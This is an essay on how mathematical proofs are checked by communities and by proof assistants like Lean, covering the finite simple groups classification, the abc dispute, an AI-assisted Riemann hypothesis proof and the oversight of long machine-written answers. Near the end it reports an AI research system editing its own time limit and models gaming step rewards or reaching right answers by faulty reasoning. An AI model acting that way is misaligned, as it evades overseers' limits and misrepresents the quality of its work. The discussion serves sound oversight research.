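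Knowing the *proof* is more demanding than knowing that the theorem is true, and no individual has ever known the whole proof in any depth. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell argue that from 2004 the community knew it, in the way that NASA knows how to build a space shuttle. Each contributor understood her own part, and some people at the centre understood how the parts fitted together. On their account, the community did not know the proof before 2004, because nobody had proved the quasithin case.

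Habgood-Coote and Tanswell's account therefore applies one of Hardwig's alternatives to the theorem and the other to the proof. Individuals can know the theorem on the community's word, but only the community knows the proof. This is more convincing than either alternative alone, but it has an awkward consequence when contributors die. Some, including Gorenstein, had died by 2004. If nobody alive understood their parts of the proof, Habgood-Coote and Tanswell would count the dead as members of the community. That may rescue the claim that the community knows the proof, but nobody could explain those parts to a reader.

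### Where the revised proof stands

In the early 1980s Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Solomon began writing a second proof. They wanted it in one series of books, relying only on a short list of background results. In 2018 Solomon expected twelve volumes and hoped to finish by 2023. The tenth, *The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups, Number 10*, by Capdeboscq, Lyons and Solomon, came out in 2023. It completes a case that took two volumes instead of the one Solomon had expected. Going by his 2018 report, two other major cases remained. An eleventh volume doesn't seem to have appeared yet.

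People sometimes take this to mean that the theorem is still unproved. In a message that Baldwin (2008) forwards in *finite simple groups*, Smith says that experts have considered the original proof complete since the quasithin volumes appeared. Smith adds that if the proof did miss a family of groups, the cause would probably be one local error, and mathematicians could add the family to the list and continue. They would have to recheck some of the proof, however, because its other parts assume that the smaller groups they deal with are already on the list.

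Two further projects use different methods. If they and the revised proof all succeed, mathematicians will have two substantially different treatments of most of the classification, according to Solomon's *Afterword* (2018) to his earlier history. The main exception is the odd order theorem, which Walter Feit and Thompson proved in 1963 in 255 pages. It shows that if a simple group has an odd number of members, that number must be prime. However, Georges Gonthier and his collaborators finished a formal, computer-checked proof of this theorem in 2012, as *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026) notes.

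### A dispute over one step

Experts who looked closely at Mason's manuscript could see what was missing, but experts in the dispute over the abc conjecture disagree about whether anything is missing.

The conjecture concerns sums of two whole numbers with no common factor, such as 5 + 7 = 12. The different primes that divide any of these three numbers are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and their product is 210. The product is usually larger than the sum, but for 5 + 27 = 32, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is only 30. The conjecture is roughly that the sum rarely exceeds the product by much. More exactly, for any power greater than 1, only finitely many such sums exceed their product raised to that power.

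In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University, posted four long papers that he said proved the abc conjecture. The dispute is about Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, which claims that one quantity is at least as large as another. The fourth paper derives the conjecture from this inequality.

The German mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing the proof with Mochizuki in March 2018. They then wrote that his argument for Corollary 3.12 had a gap too serious for small changes to repair. The argument uses many copies of the same mathematical objects, including the number line used to measure sizes. To compare sizes measured on different copies, a reader has to settle how the scales match, as when comparing inches with centimetres. According to Scholze and Stix, once a reader matches all the scales consistently, the inequality no longer gives the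 information the fourth paper needs.

Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory. In his view, they had treated as identical certain copies that the theory must keep distinct, so the fault they found was in their own simplified theory. They thought the simplification had removed nothing that mattered.

A disagreement like this can persist even if both sides agree on nearly everything else. A reader can accept that the earlier definitions make sense and that the fourth paper's calculations follow from the inequality, and still see no reason to believe the inequality. Corollary 3.12 is supposed to get a result from the earlier material. Dividing the proof among more people wouldn't help, because they would all need the same disputed step.

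A journal based at Mochizuki's institute published the papers in 2021. He was the journal's chief editor but took no part in the decision to publish. Several mathematicians close to him say they have checked the proof, while Scholze has repeated his objection in print. In 2024 Kirti Joshi, a mathematician in Arizona, claimed to have supplied the missing argument using a different approach, but both Mochizuki and Scholze rejected his claim. The dispute was still unresolved in late 2025, when Mochizuki was arguing that a formal proof in Lean could help settle it.

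Hardwig accepts that a layperson can't resolve a dispute between experts herself, and advises her to suspend belief if she can. Suspending belief doesn't mean treating a claimed proof as half established. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran argues that a proof should convince a relevant expert who considers its steps, without her having to trust the author. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell extend this standard to a community of experts, each of whom considers some of the steps. The classification arguably meets the extended standard, but the claimed proof of the abc conjecture has not, so it is more careful to record Corollary 3.12 as an assumption.

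### What a divided check needs

Each part needs a written claim that includes everything it assumes. Aschbacher had written a continuation of Mason's manuscript before he and Smith started again, and it assumed the results Mason said he had proved. When Mason's manuscript turned out to lack lemmas, it was clear which results the continuation still depended on.

Each part also needs a named person who will answer questions about it and pass it on if they leave. Mason was responsible for the quasithin case, but when he changed subjects, nobody else was responsible for finishing it. Solomon names the people doing most of the unfinished work in the revised proof.

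The record has to be usable by people who never met the authors. Gorenstein feared that the classification would disappear into old journals, and some of its "well-known" theorems had never appeared in print. The revised proof includes proofs of these. But written proofs don't preserve all of an expert's skill, so younger mathematicians have to learn the subject while older ones can still teach it. In 2015 Scientific American described Inna Capdeboscq, then 44, as one of the few younger researchers to have studied the theorem in depth. She has since co-written the tenth volume of the revised proof.

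Somebody must also compare the parts with one another. When Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon planned their series, they expected the work on quasithin groups to cover a slightly wider class than before. Aschbacher and Smith, who already had an enormous task, kept to the narrower class. Neither project covered the groups in between, and in 2018 Solomon said that finishing on time depended mainly on those groups.

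In Hardwig's chain, E could do this job. A record of the Euclid example might begin like this:

| Claim | Relies on | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor | Ordinary arithmetic | A |
| No prime on the list divides the new number | How B makes the new number | B |
| The new number has a prime factor | A's claim; how C makes the new number | C |
| A prime is missing from the list | B's claim and C's claim | D |

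Suppose the list is 2 and 7. B multiplies them and adds 1, which gives 15, but C misreads the instructions and adds 2 instead, which gives 16. B is right that neither 2 nor 7 divides 15, and C is right that 16 has a prime factor. D trusts them both and wrongly concludes that C's prime factor is missing from the list, when the only prime factor of 16 is 2, which is on the list. E can find the mistake without redoing anyone's work by asking B and C what they mean by "the new number".

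## Letting a program check every step

B and C went wrong because they used one name for two different numbers. A *proof assistant* would have prevented this. It is a program in which people write definitions, statements and proofs in an exact language, where a name has only one definition at a time. A *formal proof* is a proof written in such a language with every step spelled out. The program checks every step, and it checks the six-thousandth in the same way as the first.

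### How a proof assistant works

Lean is a proof assistant that began at Microsoft in the early 2010s as a tool for checking software. In Lean, Euclid's theorem looks like this:

```
theorem euclid (L : List ℕ) (h : ∀ p ∈ L, Nat.Prime p) :
    ∃ q, Nat.Prime q ∧ q ∉ L
```

The first bracket introduces a list L of whole numbers, and the second assumes that every p in L is prime. The part after the last colon is the claim that some q is prime and is not in L. There is no need to specify that L is finite, because lists in Lean always are.

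To prove the theorem, an author gives Lean commands called tactics. One tactic might search a library for a useful fact, and another might simplify a formula. Lean turns the tactics into a complete proof that names the rule or earlier theorem behind every step. The *kernel*, a small part of the program, then checks each step and accepts or rejects it. It rejects line 3 of Euclid's argument unless the author supplies the two facts that the printed version left out.

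Readers don't have to trust the person or program that wrote a proof. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), a set of notes for an MIT course, describes the proof assistant's design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. Even if a tactic has a bug or a language model guessed every line, the kernel still checks each step.

An author can leave part of a proof for later by writing *sorry* in its place. Lean gives a warning and lets her use the statement as if she had proved it. As *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains, this lets people assume a famous unproved conjecture and rigorously formalise everything that follows from it. The gap does no harm as long as somebody notices the warning.

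An *axiom* is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses the same three. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another lets a proof pick a member of any collection that isn't empty. The third lets a proof treat related objects as one object, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction. Anyone can add more axioms, including the theorem she is supposed to prove. A short command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly, and any *sorry* shows up in the same list.

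The kernel is itself a program, and Lean has had bugs. But its rules are public, and people have written independent kernels in several programming languages. A bug in one is unlikely to appear in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. One of these kernels is written in Lean, which makes it less independent than the others. *Lean4Lean* (2024) says it is still worth having because people can use Lean to prove things about how it behaves.

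With a kernel, doubt no longer builds up over the steps as Hume described. If a human checker had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly approving each statement, she would have only about a 23 per cent chance of checking all 1.48 million statements in one proof discussed below without a mistake. A kernel without bugs makes no mistakes, however long the proof is. If there is a bug, a longer proof is more likely to run into it, but the total risk can't exceed the chance that the kernel has a bug or the computer has a fault. People can reduce that chance by running a second kernel on a second computer. This doesn't protect against a flaw in the rules that all the kernels share, just as Ruth and Omar couldn't find the errors that neither of them could see.

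### Whether the statement says what somebody meant

*An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) says that a proof which passes the kernel is guaranteed to establish its statement, without anybody having to read the proof. That is true, apart from bugs, but the guarantee covers only the formal statement. If the theorem above were about the list 2 and 7 instead of L, its proof would pass just as easily. Someone still has to read the statement to check that it expresses the intended claim.

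The mistake can be harder to see. Suppose the author had written the second bracket like this:

```
(h : ∀ p, p ∈ L ∧ Nat.Prime p)
```

She meant "every p in the list is prime", but the assumption she wrote means that every whole number is in the list and is prime. No list satisfies that, so the theorem applies to nothing. The kernel will still accept a very short proof of it, because anything follows from an impossible assumption. Leibniz's warning about "the largest prime" was about the same kind of mistake. The author would discover the error as soon as she tried to use the theorem on the list 2 and 7, because she would have to show that 3 is in the list.

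Definitions can fail in the same way. In May 2025, Mauro González told a Lean discussion forum (*MENTA v6*) that he had formalised a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and that Lean had verified it without any *sorry*. Five minutes later another member, Michael Rothgang, pointed to lines in the file where a comment called the zeta function a stub, meaning a stand-in that a programmer means to replace. A theorem about the stand-in does not establish anything about the zeta function itself, which is what the Riemann hypothesis is about.

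Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the *zeta function*, which takes a complex number a + bi and gives back another. Mathematicians want to know where the result is 0. It is 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann's hypothesis is that at every other zero, the real part a is exactly ½. If he was right, a standard formula for counting primes is never far wrong. For the first trillion whole numbers, the formula gives about 37.6 billion primes and is off by about 38,000.

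Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they put this statement into Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean. In the formal version, if the zeta function is 0 at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The statement excludes 1 because of a convention in Lean. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires a function like this one to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one there. A reader therefore needs to know both the mathematics and Lean's conventions to judge whether a formal statement is faithful.

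A formal proof mentioned in a paper's title may also cover only part of the argument. *More than 83.69% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) lists what Lean checked, including a lemma about counting and the way the main pieces combine, and five items that Lean did not check. The formal proof assumes these five items, so Lean has shown that the conclusion follows if they are right. A related paper, *More than 83.9% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026), puts its main statements in five short files, with *sorry* in place of each proof. The proofs are in other files, so a reader can study the five short files closely and leave the proofs to the kernel.

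### Cannonballs and coloured maps

The most famous case of referees giving up on a proof led directly to a formal proof. In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent. Thomas Hales, with his student Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof in 1998. It had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data, which dealt with thousands of possible arrangements. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* reported after about four years that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The journal published the written part in 2005.

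The referees gave the figure of 99 per cent to describe their confidence in the proof. They had checked much of the text and found it sound, but ran out of energy before they could check the rest. Hales wanted more certainty, so in 2003 he started a project to write the whole proof, including the calculations, in two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. He and a large team finished in 2014 and published in 2017.

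By then Georges Gonthier had formalised the four-colour theorem in Coq. He finished in 2005 and described the work in 2008. His formal proof contains both the hand-written and computer parts of the argument, so the kernel also checks that they use the same list of arrangements.

Peter Scholze, who objected to the claimed proof of the abc conjecture, turned to Lean because he doubted one of his own proofs. Though he is one of the world's leading mathematicians, he told Quanta Magazine (2021) that he didn't think he could rebuild the argument in his head. It had many parts, and he found it hard to tell how much changing one would affect another. An argument like that is hard to divide into smaller pieces. In 2020 he asked Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London whether people could write the proof in Lean, and by the following summer a group of volunteers had confirmed the part that worried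 him most.

Work like this used to take teams of experts years. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) says Leonardo de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded the nonprofit Lean Focused Research Organization in 2023. The organization has made Lean much easier to use, but language models have made a larger difference. Buzzard began formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2024 with several years of funding. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that in 2026 Anthropic's Claude finished a formal proof of the theorem in eleven days and about 14 million lines. Buzzard pointed out that Claude had taken a somewhat different route through the literature from his team's, which left the team with work to do.

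### Burge on what a computer's proof gives

Whether a person can *know* a theorem because a computer has proved it depends partly on the old question of how a reader can rely on her memory. Tymoczko thought the four-colour proof made mathematics depend on experience. Tyler Burge argued that a reader can rely on her memory without using premises about it, and he extended this argument to machines in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998).

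Burge held that seeing a result on a screen, like hearing a colleague announce one, makes a person's belief possible but doesn't justify it. In his view, people are entitled to accept what an intelligible source presents as true unless they have a reason for doubt, because intelligible messages normally come, directly or indirectly, from something that reasons. People built the computer to extend their own reasoning, so a person can know a theorem a priori from the computer's report, though with less certainty than if she had followed a short proof herself.

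This is a reasonable account of how somebody who hears about the four-colour theorem, and has no reason to doubt it, comes to know it. Someone checking a proof has a harder time using the account, because she usually has reasons for doubt. González's file was intelligible and Lean had accepted it, but it did not establish anything about the zeta function. To set such doubts aside, she relies on facts about which kernels ran on which files and who read the statement, all of which she learns from experience. Burge can accept this, since he allows that premises about a source become part of the justification once there is a special reason to doubt it, as there nearly always is with a large machine-written proof.

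### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He linked to 14 archives of Lean code instead of publishing an ordinary proof. The archives held 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, that is about seven times the size of Mathlib, and only one file contained comments for human readers.

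Alpöge and Claude had worked on it from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge replaced the technique with a series of transformations, each applied to the result of the last, and that Claude determined how many were needed. In a footnote, Alpöge admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

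The note also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge said on 23 November that this had been a joke, and apologised, but newspapers had already printed the number, and some still repeated it in December. The joke does not affect the Lean code, which anyone could download.

The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative certified the proof on 21 November, one day after its release. Their joint statement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), covers both the proof and the formal statement. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that two separate comparison tools had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files was the one already in Mathlib. This mattered because Loeffler and Stoll had written Mathlib's version before this proof existed, and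 other people had read it, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have chosen a formal statement that was easier to prove.

The groups ran several kernels, two of which, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. They ran the kernels on an export of the proof, which contains only the steps, rather than on the source files. Lean files can run programs while Lean reads them, so a malicious file could in principle interfere with the check.

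Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his own checks, and the press reported many of the details:

- All 175,187 files compiled without errors.
- The independent kernel nanoda accepted the export in about 28 minutes, and con-leche in just over three.
- A third, lean4lean, passed every file. Five of them hit a limit on computation the first time and passed when he raised it.
- The five main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms.
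- He tested whether the result could be used to prove other statements that mathematicians know to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

The last of these, which HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) describes, tests the statement more than the proof. If the formal version had been subtly wrong, it would probably have failed to connect with the other forms. On 22 November some checks were still running, including a check of the full export by Lean's own kernel, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo compiled the files and examined the axioms separately. His run of nanoda covered 1,484,729 statements and definitions, TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean* reports.

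The five theorems include a generalised version about a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, but they don't cover the wider families that number theorists study.

### From 17 million lines to six pages

A project called rh-trim then mapped the code and found that the final argument took up only 6.6 per cent of it. Most of the rest built up established theories that Mathlib did not yet contain. The project also tried to shorten the proof automatically by deleting everything the main theorems never used, but it could remove only about 8 per cent, and ITHome reports that the shortened version never compiled.

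A tool that deletes unused code can't do much about steps that are used but wasteful. Suppose a lemma takes 500 lines to prove a general fact, and the only theorem that relies on it needs just one easy case, which has a two-line proof. The tool keeps the lemma because the theorem uses it.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released two rewritten versions that prove the same five theorems. One, meant for readers, has about 300,000 lines of code and much explanation. The other has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. An ordinary computer can build it in one or two hours, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful one. Sernau said he replaced definitions with what they stood for, which gave a long, flat proof, then looked for simplifications and repackaged the result. In the terms used earlier, he broke up the chunks because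 the waste lay across their boundaries, then made new ones. Some parts needed entirely new arguments.

Rubinstein finished checking the compact version on 26 November, and Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the tools found no errors. The kernel made this speed possible because anyone who changed a step could find out within hours whether the theorem still followed. When people shorten an ordinary proof, any change could break it, so somebody has to read it again.

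Even 76,000 lines of Lean are very hard for a person to read, and Sernau's team warned that no mathematician had read the new versions in full. People outside the team have written guides in ordinary language. Rubinstein wrote one with the help of several AI systems, and its second version, dated 22 November, is 265 pages long and unfinished. One of his guides states 13 hypotheses without proving them, so a reader can follow the outline of the argument but must rely on the formal proof for those parts or work them out herself.

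Rubinstein has also set out the central argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* picks out one idea, constructing objects that are highly divisible yet limited in size. A simple example shows how these two properties conflict: a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 must be 0. The proof needs something far more elaborate, but a reader who knows what the objects are for can begin to understand its plan.

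Two other written versions, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, follow the formal proof much more closely. AI systems did a large share of the writing, and by the end of November no independent person had reviewed either in full. This creates a new kind of risk, that a fluent account may describe a different argument from the one in the files. The kernel checked the Lean code, but it can't check an English description of it. On 2 December Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, released a much shorter account, the six-page note *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), she built on Rubinstein's guide and Sernau's simplification and left out the computational detail to show the central mechanism.

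In less than two weeks, the proof had gone from a form that nobody could read to a six-page version that a specialist could read in one short sitting. Six pages can give only the plan of the proof, though, and specialists have yet to say how well the plan matches the details. Wolfram's 307-step proof is tiny by comparison, but nobody had produced a readable version of it in 25 years.

There may be a second proof. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Alessandro Masullo released an unfinished draft of about 900 pages, written over almost 12 years without AI. According to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, his former supervisor, Brian Conrad of Stanford, called it credible and without major gaps. The draft takes a completely different approach. If it holds up, it will give mathematicians a reason to believe the hypothesis that doesn't depend on Lean.

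### Navier–Stokes and the quasi-Riemann hypothesis

Two other results from the same autumn show a limit of formal checking. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching an infinite speed. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a smooth flow can break down, and Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the company had fully formalized its result in Lean. OpenAI's proof allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed the stronger result that a flow can break down with no outside force.

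"The Navier–Stokes problem" can therefore refer to at least two different formal statements. The official description of the prize problem allows a breakdown under an outside force, so OpenAI's version is legitimate, but a physicist who wants to know what a fluid does when left alone needs the version without an outside force. A kernel would accept correct proofs of both, and its output would not show the difference. The second proof also depends on a numerical certificate, a record of calculations, that its authors had not yet released when the Hindustan Times reported on it in late November. Nobody else can complete the check until they release it.

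The *quasi-Riemann hypothesis* is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. It requires the real parts of the zeros only to stay below some fixed number less than 1, not to equal ½. OpenAI made two claims about it in October, in a release of some 722 papers. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) gives reasons for caution about the whole collection. OpenAI had already withdrawn at least three of the papers for errors in calculation and corrected another twelve. It claimed formal proofs for about 42 per cent of the collection, but AI systems don't always translate statements correctly from English into Lean.

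People reportedly cut a 49-page paper on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to half a page. If that is right, a reader can check the argument herself, without Lean. Sernau, by contrast, made a proof more than 200 times shorter, and it was still too long to read. It is worth looking for a short argument before spending months on a long one.

### Whether certainty should come first

Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. An author normally takes responsibility for a proof. Mason failed to do this for the quasithin groups, and nobody could do it for most of Alpöge's proof. Alpöge said openly that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, and he promised to write it up properly. The number theorist Frank Calegari, who tells his students that understanding is the goal, defended him. He compared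 Alpöge to someone who had found the right book in a library of all possible books and did not claim to have written it.

De Moura, who created Lean, argues that having certainty before understanding is progress. The two weeks after 20 November support his view, because Rubinstein and Holtz could study the argument knowing that it worked. When a step looked wrong, they could assume they had misread it. Readers in the abc dispute have never had that assurance, and they have argued for more than ten years about whether there is anything to understand.

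But the Riemann hypothesis is an unusually favorable example, because it is the most famous problem in mathematics and hundreds of people wanted to work on the proof. Most of OpenAI's 722 papers will not get that attention. The mathematician Henry Cohn has expressed the worry in terms of *technical debt*, programmers' term for the future work they create when they do something quickly and leave the tidying for later. A theorem that nobody understands is safe to use if its formal statement is right, but people who build on a hundred such theorems will have trouble when they need to change or extend one. This seems to be the best argument against treating explanation as optional.

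De Toffoli and Duede (2026) go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* and propose defining a proof as something that people can share and understand and that gives them insight. By this definition, what Alpöge released in November was not a proof. They have a point about ordinary practice, since mathematicians' proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, and something other than perfect correctness must make them valuable. But their definition would make it awkward to describe what happened. Before 20 November nobody was entitled to be sure of the Riemann hypothesis, and by the end of the month many people were. It is clearer to say that these people had verification but not understanding than to say that they had no proof.

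Many mathematicians missed having an explanation of the result. "We really wanted to know why it was true," said James Maynard of Oxford, who had never much doubted that it was. On the day of the release he was 98 or 99 per cent confident in the proof, about as confident as the Kepler referees were after four years. Terence Tao had said in March that people prize such problems because they expect a solution to need new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields.

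Tao separates five things that a single paper used to do together: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, digesting it and incorporating it into the rest of mathematics. The Riemann proof had got through them very unevenly by early December 2026:

| Stage | How far it had gone |
|---|---|
| Generating | Complete by 16 November |
| Verifying | Several kernels had accepted both the original and the compact version |
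| Explaining | Guides of several lengths, the most detailed of them unfinished or unreviewed |
| Digesting | Specialists had only begun to work through the ideas |
| Incorporating | A first attempt to extend the method to other functions |

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof of the hypothesis, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules came from "a pre-AI era". They still suit this case rather well, since the two-year wait leaves time for the later stages.

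### An order for the checks

Someone judging a machine-checked result can start with the quick checks whose failure would make the others pointless. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a post by the software company noze, lists three things the kernel does not settle: the axioms, the shortcuts and the faithfulness of the statement. This section covers those three first.

1. Read the formal statement, along with every definition it uses, and compare it with the claim that somebody wanted. Then use it on a simple case and derive a known consequence. This establishes that the theorem is the right one, and no program can do it alone.
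2. Run a comparison tool to confirm that the theorem in the proof files is the one just read. It is easy to read one file and check another.
3. List the axioms. If only the standard three appear, the proof contains no *sorry* and no hidden assumption. Any other axiom may be a shortcut, such as a command that hands part of the check to a much larger program than the kernel.
4. Build the proof from its source files on an isolated computer. This shows that the files are complete and that other people can reproduce the result.
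5. Run Lean's kernel and at least one independent kernel on an export. This establishes that every step follows from what it relies on.
6. Find out what lies outside the formal proof, such as numerical calculations or parts that enter as assumptions, and check those by other means.
7. Ask for an explanation, and compare its main claims with the formal statements of the corresponding lemmas. This adds little to the certainty of the theorem, but people need it if they want to reuse the method.

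A result announced on 29 November shows why the third check shouldn't wait. The company Axiom Math said it had extended Alpöge's method to another family of functions. By the next day an independent check had confirmed that the code compiled and that it relied on three further axioms, which Axiom Math had declared. Each axiom stands for a theorem that the company took from published papers without proving it in Lean. Somebody therefore has to repeat the first check for each axiom, comparing its formal wording with the published theorem, condition by condition. If an axiom is even slightly stronger than the theorem in its paper, Lean will still accept every step, but the extension may be false.

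## Checking long machine-written answers that no program can certify

Lean's kernel can check 17 million lines because exact rules determine whether each step follows. Nobody has written such rules for deciding whether a summary is fair, a market analysis is sound, or a change to a program will cause trouble next year. Most long answers from language models need this kind of judgment, so people have to check them, often with help from other models that also make mistakes.

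Ordinary programs can still verify some steps. Suppose a model reads a company's annual report and answers that revenue grew by 15 per cent, from $80 million to $92 million. A program can check the arithmetic and confirm that both figures appear on the pages the model cites. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) describes a system for financial questions with a checker like this, which does not need the correct answer to work.

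But suppose $5 million of the new revenue came from a rival that the company bought during the year. Leaving that revenue out shows how the original business is doing, and gives growth of about 9 per cent. Every step that the program approved is correct, but the steps answer a different question. Because the program has checked the arithmetic, the reader can concentrate on whether the model calculated the right thing.

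### Judging the answer or judging the steps

When somebody already knows the correct answer, comparing the model's answer with it takes almost no effort. But this check also accepts bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. A man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the problem asks how many masks he uses every two days. A model worked out that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got 12, which is correct.

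The researchers, at the AI company DeepMind, trained a model on school problems like this one in two ways: by having it learn from its own attempts that reached the right final answer, whatever their steps, and by having it imitate complete solutions written by people. Some versions also chose among 96 attempts using a *scorer*, a second model trained to estimate whether a solution is correct. Human raters then looked for wrong steps in solutions to 200 problems that each version had answered correctly.

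| What the model learned from | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Complete solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers, with a scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Complete solutions, with a scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |

The two methods seemed nearly equal when judged only by final answers, but hidden mistakes were much more common when the model had learned from final answers alone. But the raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The 12.4 per cent figure is an average, and it would be 2.1 per cent if both raters had to find a mistake and 22.8 per cent if one was enough.

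Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder mathematics problems and far more human labour in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 machine-written solutions for OpenAI, usually stopping at the first mistake. Most of these solutions had a wrong final answer but were rated highly by the best scorer so far, because labels on such cases would improve it most. The team trained a new scorer on the labels. It rates a whole solution by estimating the chance that each step is correct and multiplying the estimates, as in the formula for a 200-step proof.

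With this scorer choosing among many attempts, the system solved 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems. The team also tested it on more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which the underlying model could not have seen. On these, the scorer trained on steps picked a correct solution 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for one trained on final answers and 61.3 per cent for taking the most common answer.

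Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra information in step labels. When a 20-step solution is wrong, a label on the first bad step locates the error, whereas a label on the answer shows only that there is one. Because the two scorers had learned from different solutions, the team also ran a smaller comparison using identical solutions. Labelling steps still worked better, though in that experiment the large scorer supplied the labels instead of people.

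Later work is less favourable to labelling steps as a way to train models. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had tried the method for its reasoning model R1 and dropped it, partly because it was hard to define a step or to check automatically whether one was correct. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about the training data, learning from overall results is not fundamentally harder than learning from every step. The practical difference can still be large, because the amount of data needed may grow with some power of the number of steps, such as the square, which is 10,000 for 100 steps.

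A textbook chapter in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares rewards for final answers with rewards for individual steps. Final-answer rewards are easy to collect but don't show which step caused a failure. Step rewards give more information, but they are harder to collect, and a model can exploit them more easily if the designers specify them badly. For instance, if the total reward is the sum of the step scores, a model can increase its reward by adding trivial steps that are certain to score well.

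All this concerns training, where somebody usually knows the right answers. A person reading a new analysis doesn't know them, so she has to look at the steps whether or not step labels are the best way to train a model. Mathematics is also an easy case because a bad step usually spoils the answer, while in other work it can help produce an answer that looks good.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes an example from Sakana AI's research system, The AI Scientist. When an experiment ran past its time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. A person who saw only the finished result would have no reason to suspect this. Passi and Singh, who studied a biology laboratory that tests AI agents, argue that a scientific result is worth little without an acceptable method behind it.

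### Summarising a book the checker hasn't read

Reading every step can take more time than anyone has. At OpenAI, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried to train a model to summarise whole novels without asking people to read them (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). A person needed over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to write a summary, more than 50 times as long as judging one small part of the work.

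The program first cut each book into about 200 passages of a few hundred words, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarised the result. This was repeated until one summary covered the whole book. People compared rival summaries at every level, and the model learned from their choices.

| Level | What the person saw | What she judged |
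|---|---|---|
| Passages | A few hundred words of the novel, with summaries of what came before | A summary of the passage |
| Groups of passages | 10 to 13 summaries | A summary of those summaries |
| Whole book | A handful of longer summaries | The final summary |

Above the lowest level, nobody compared a summary with the novel. The judges were told to treat the text in front of them as correct, which kept each task small but let errors through.

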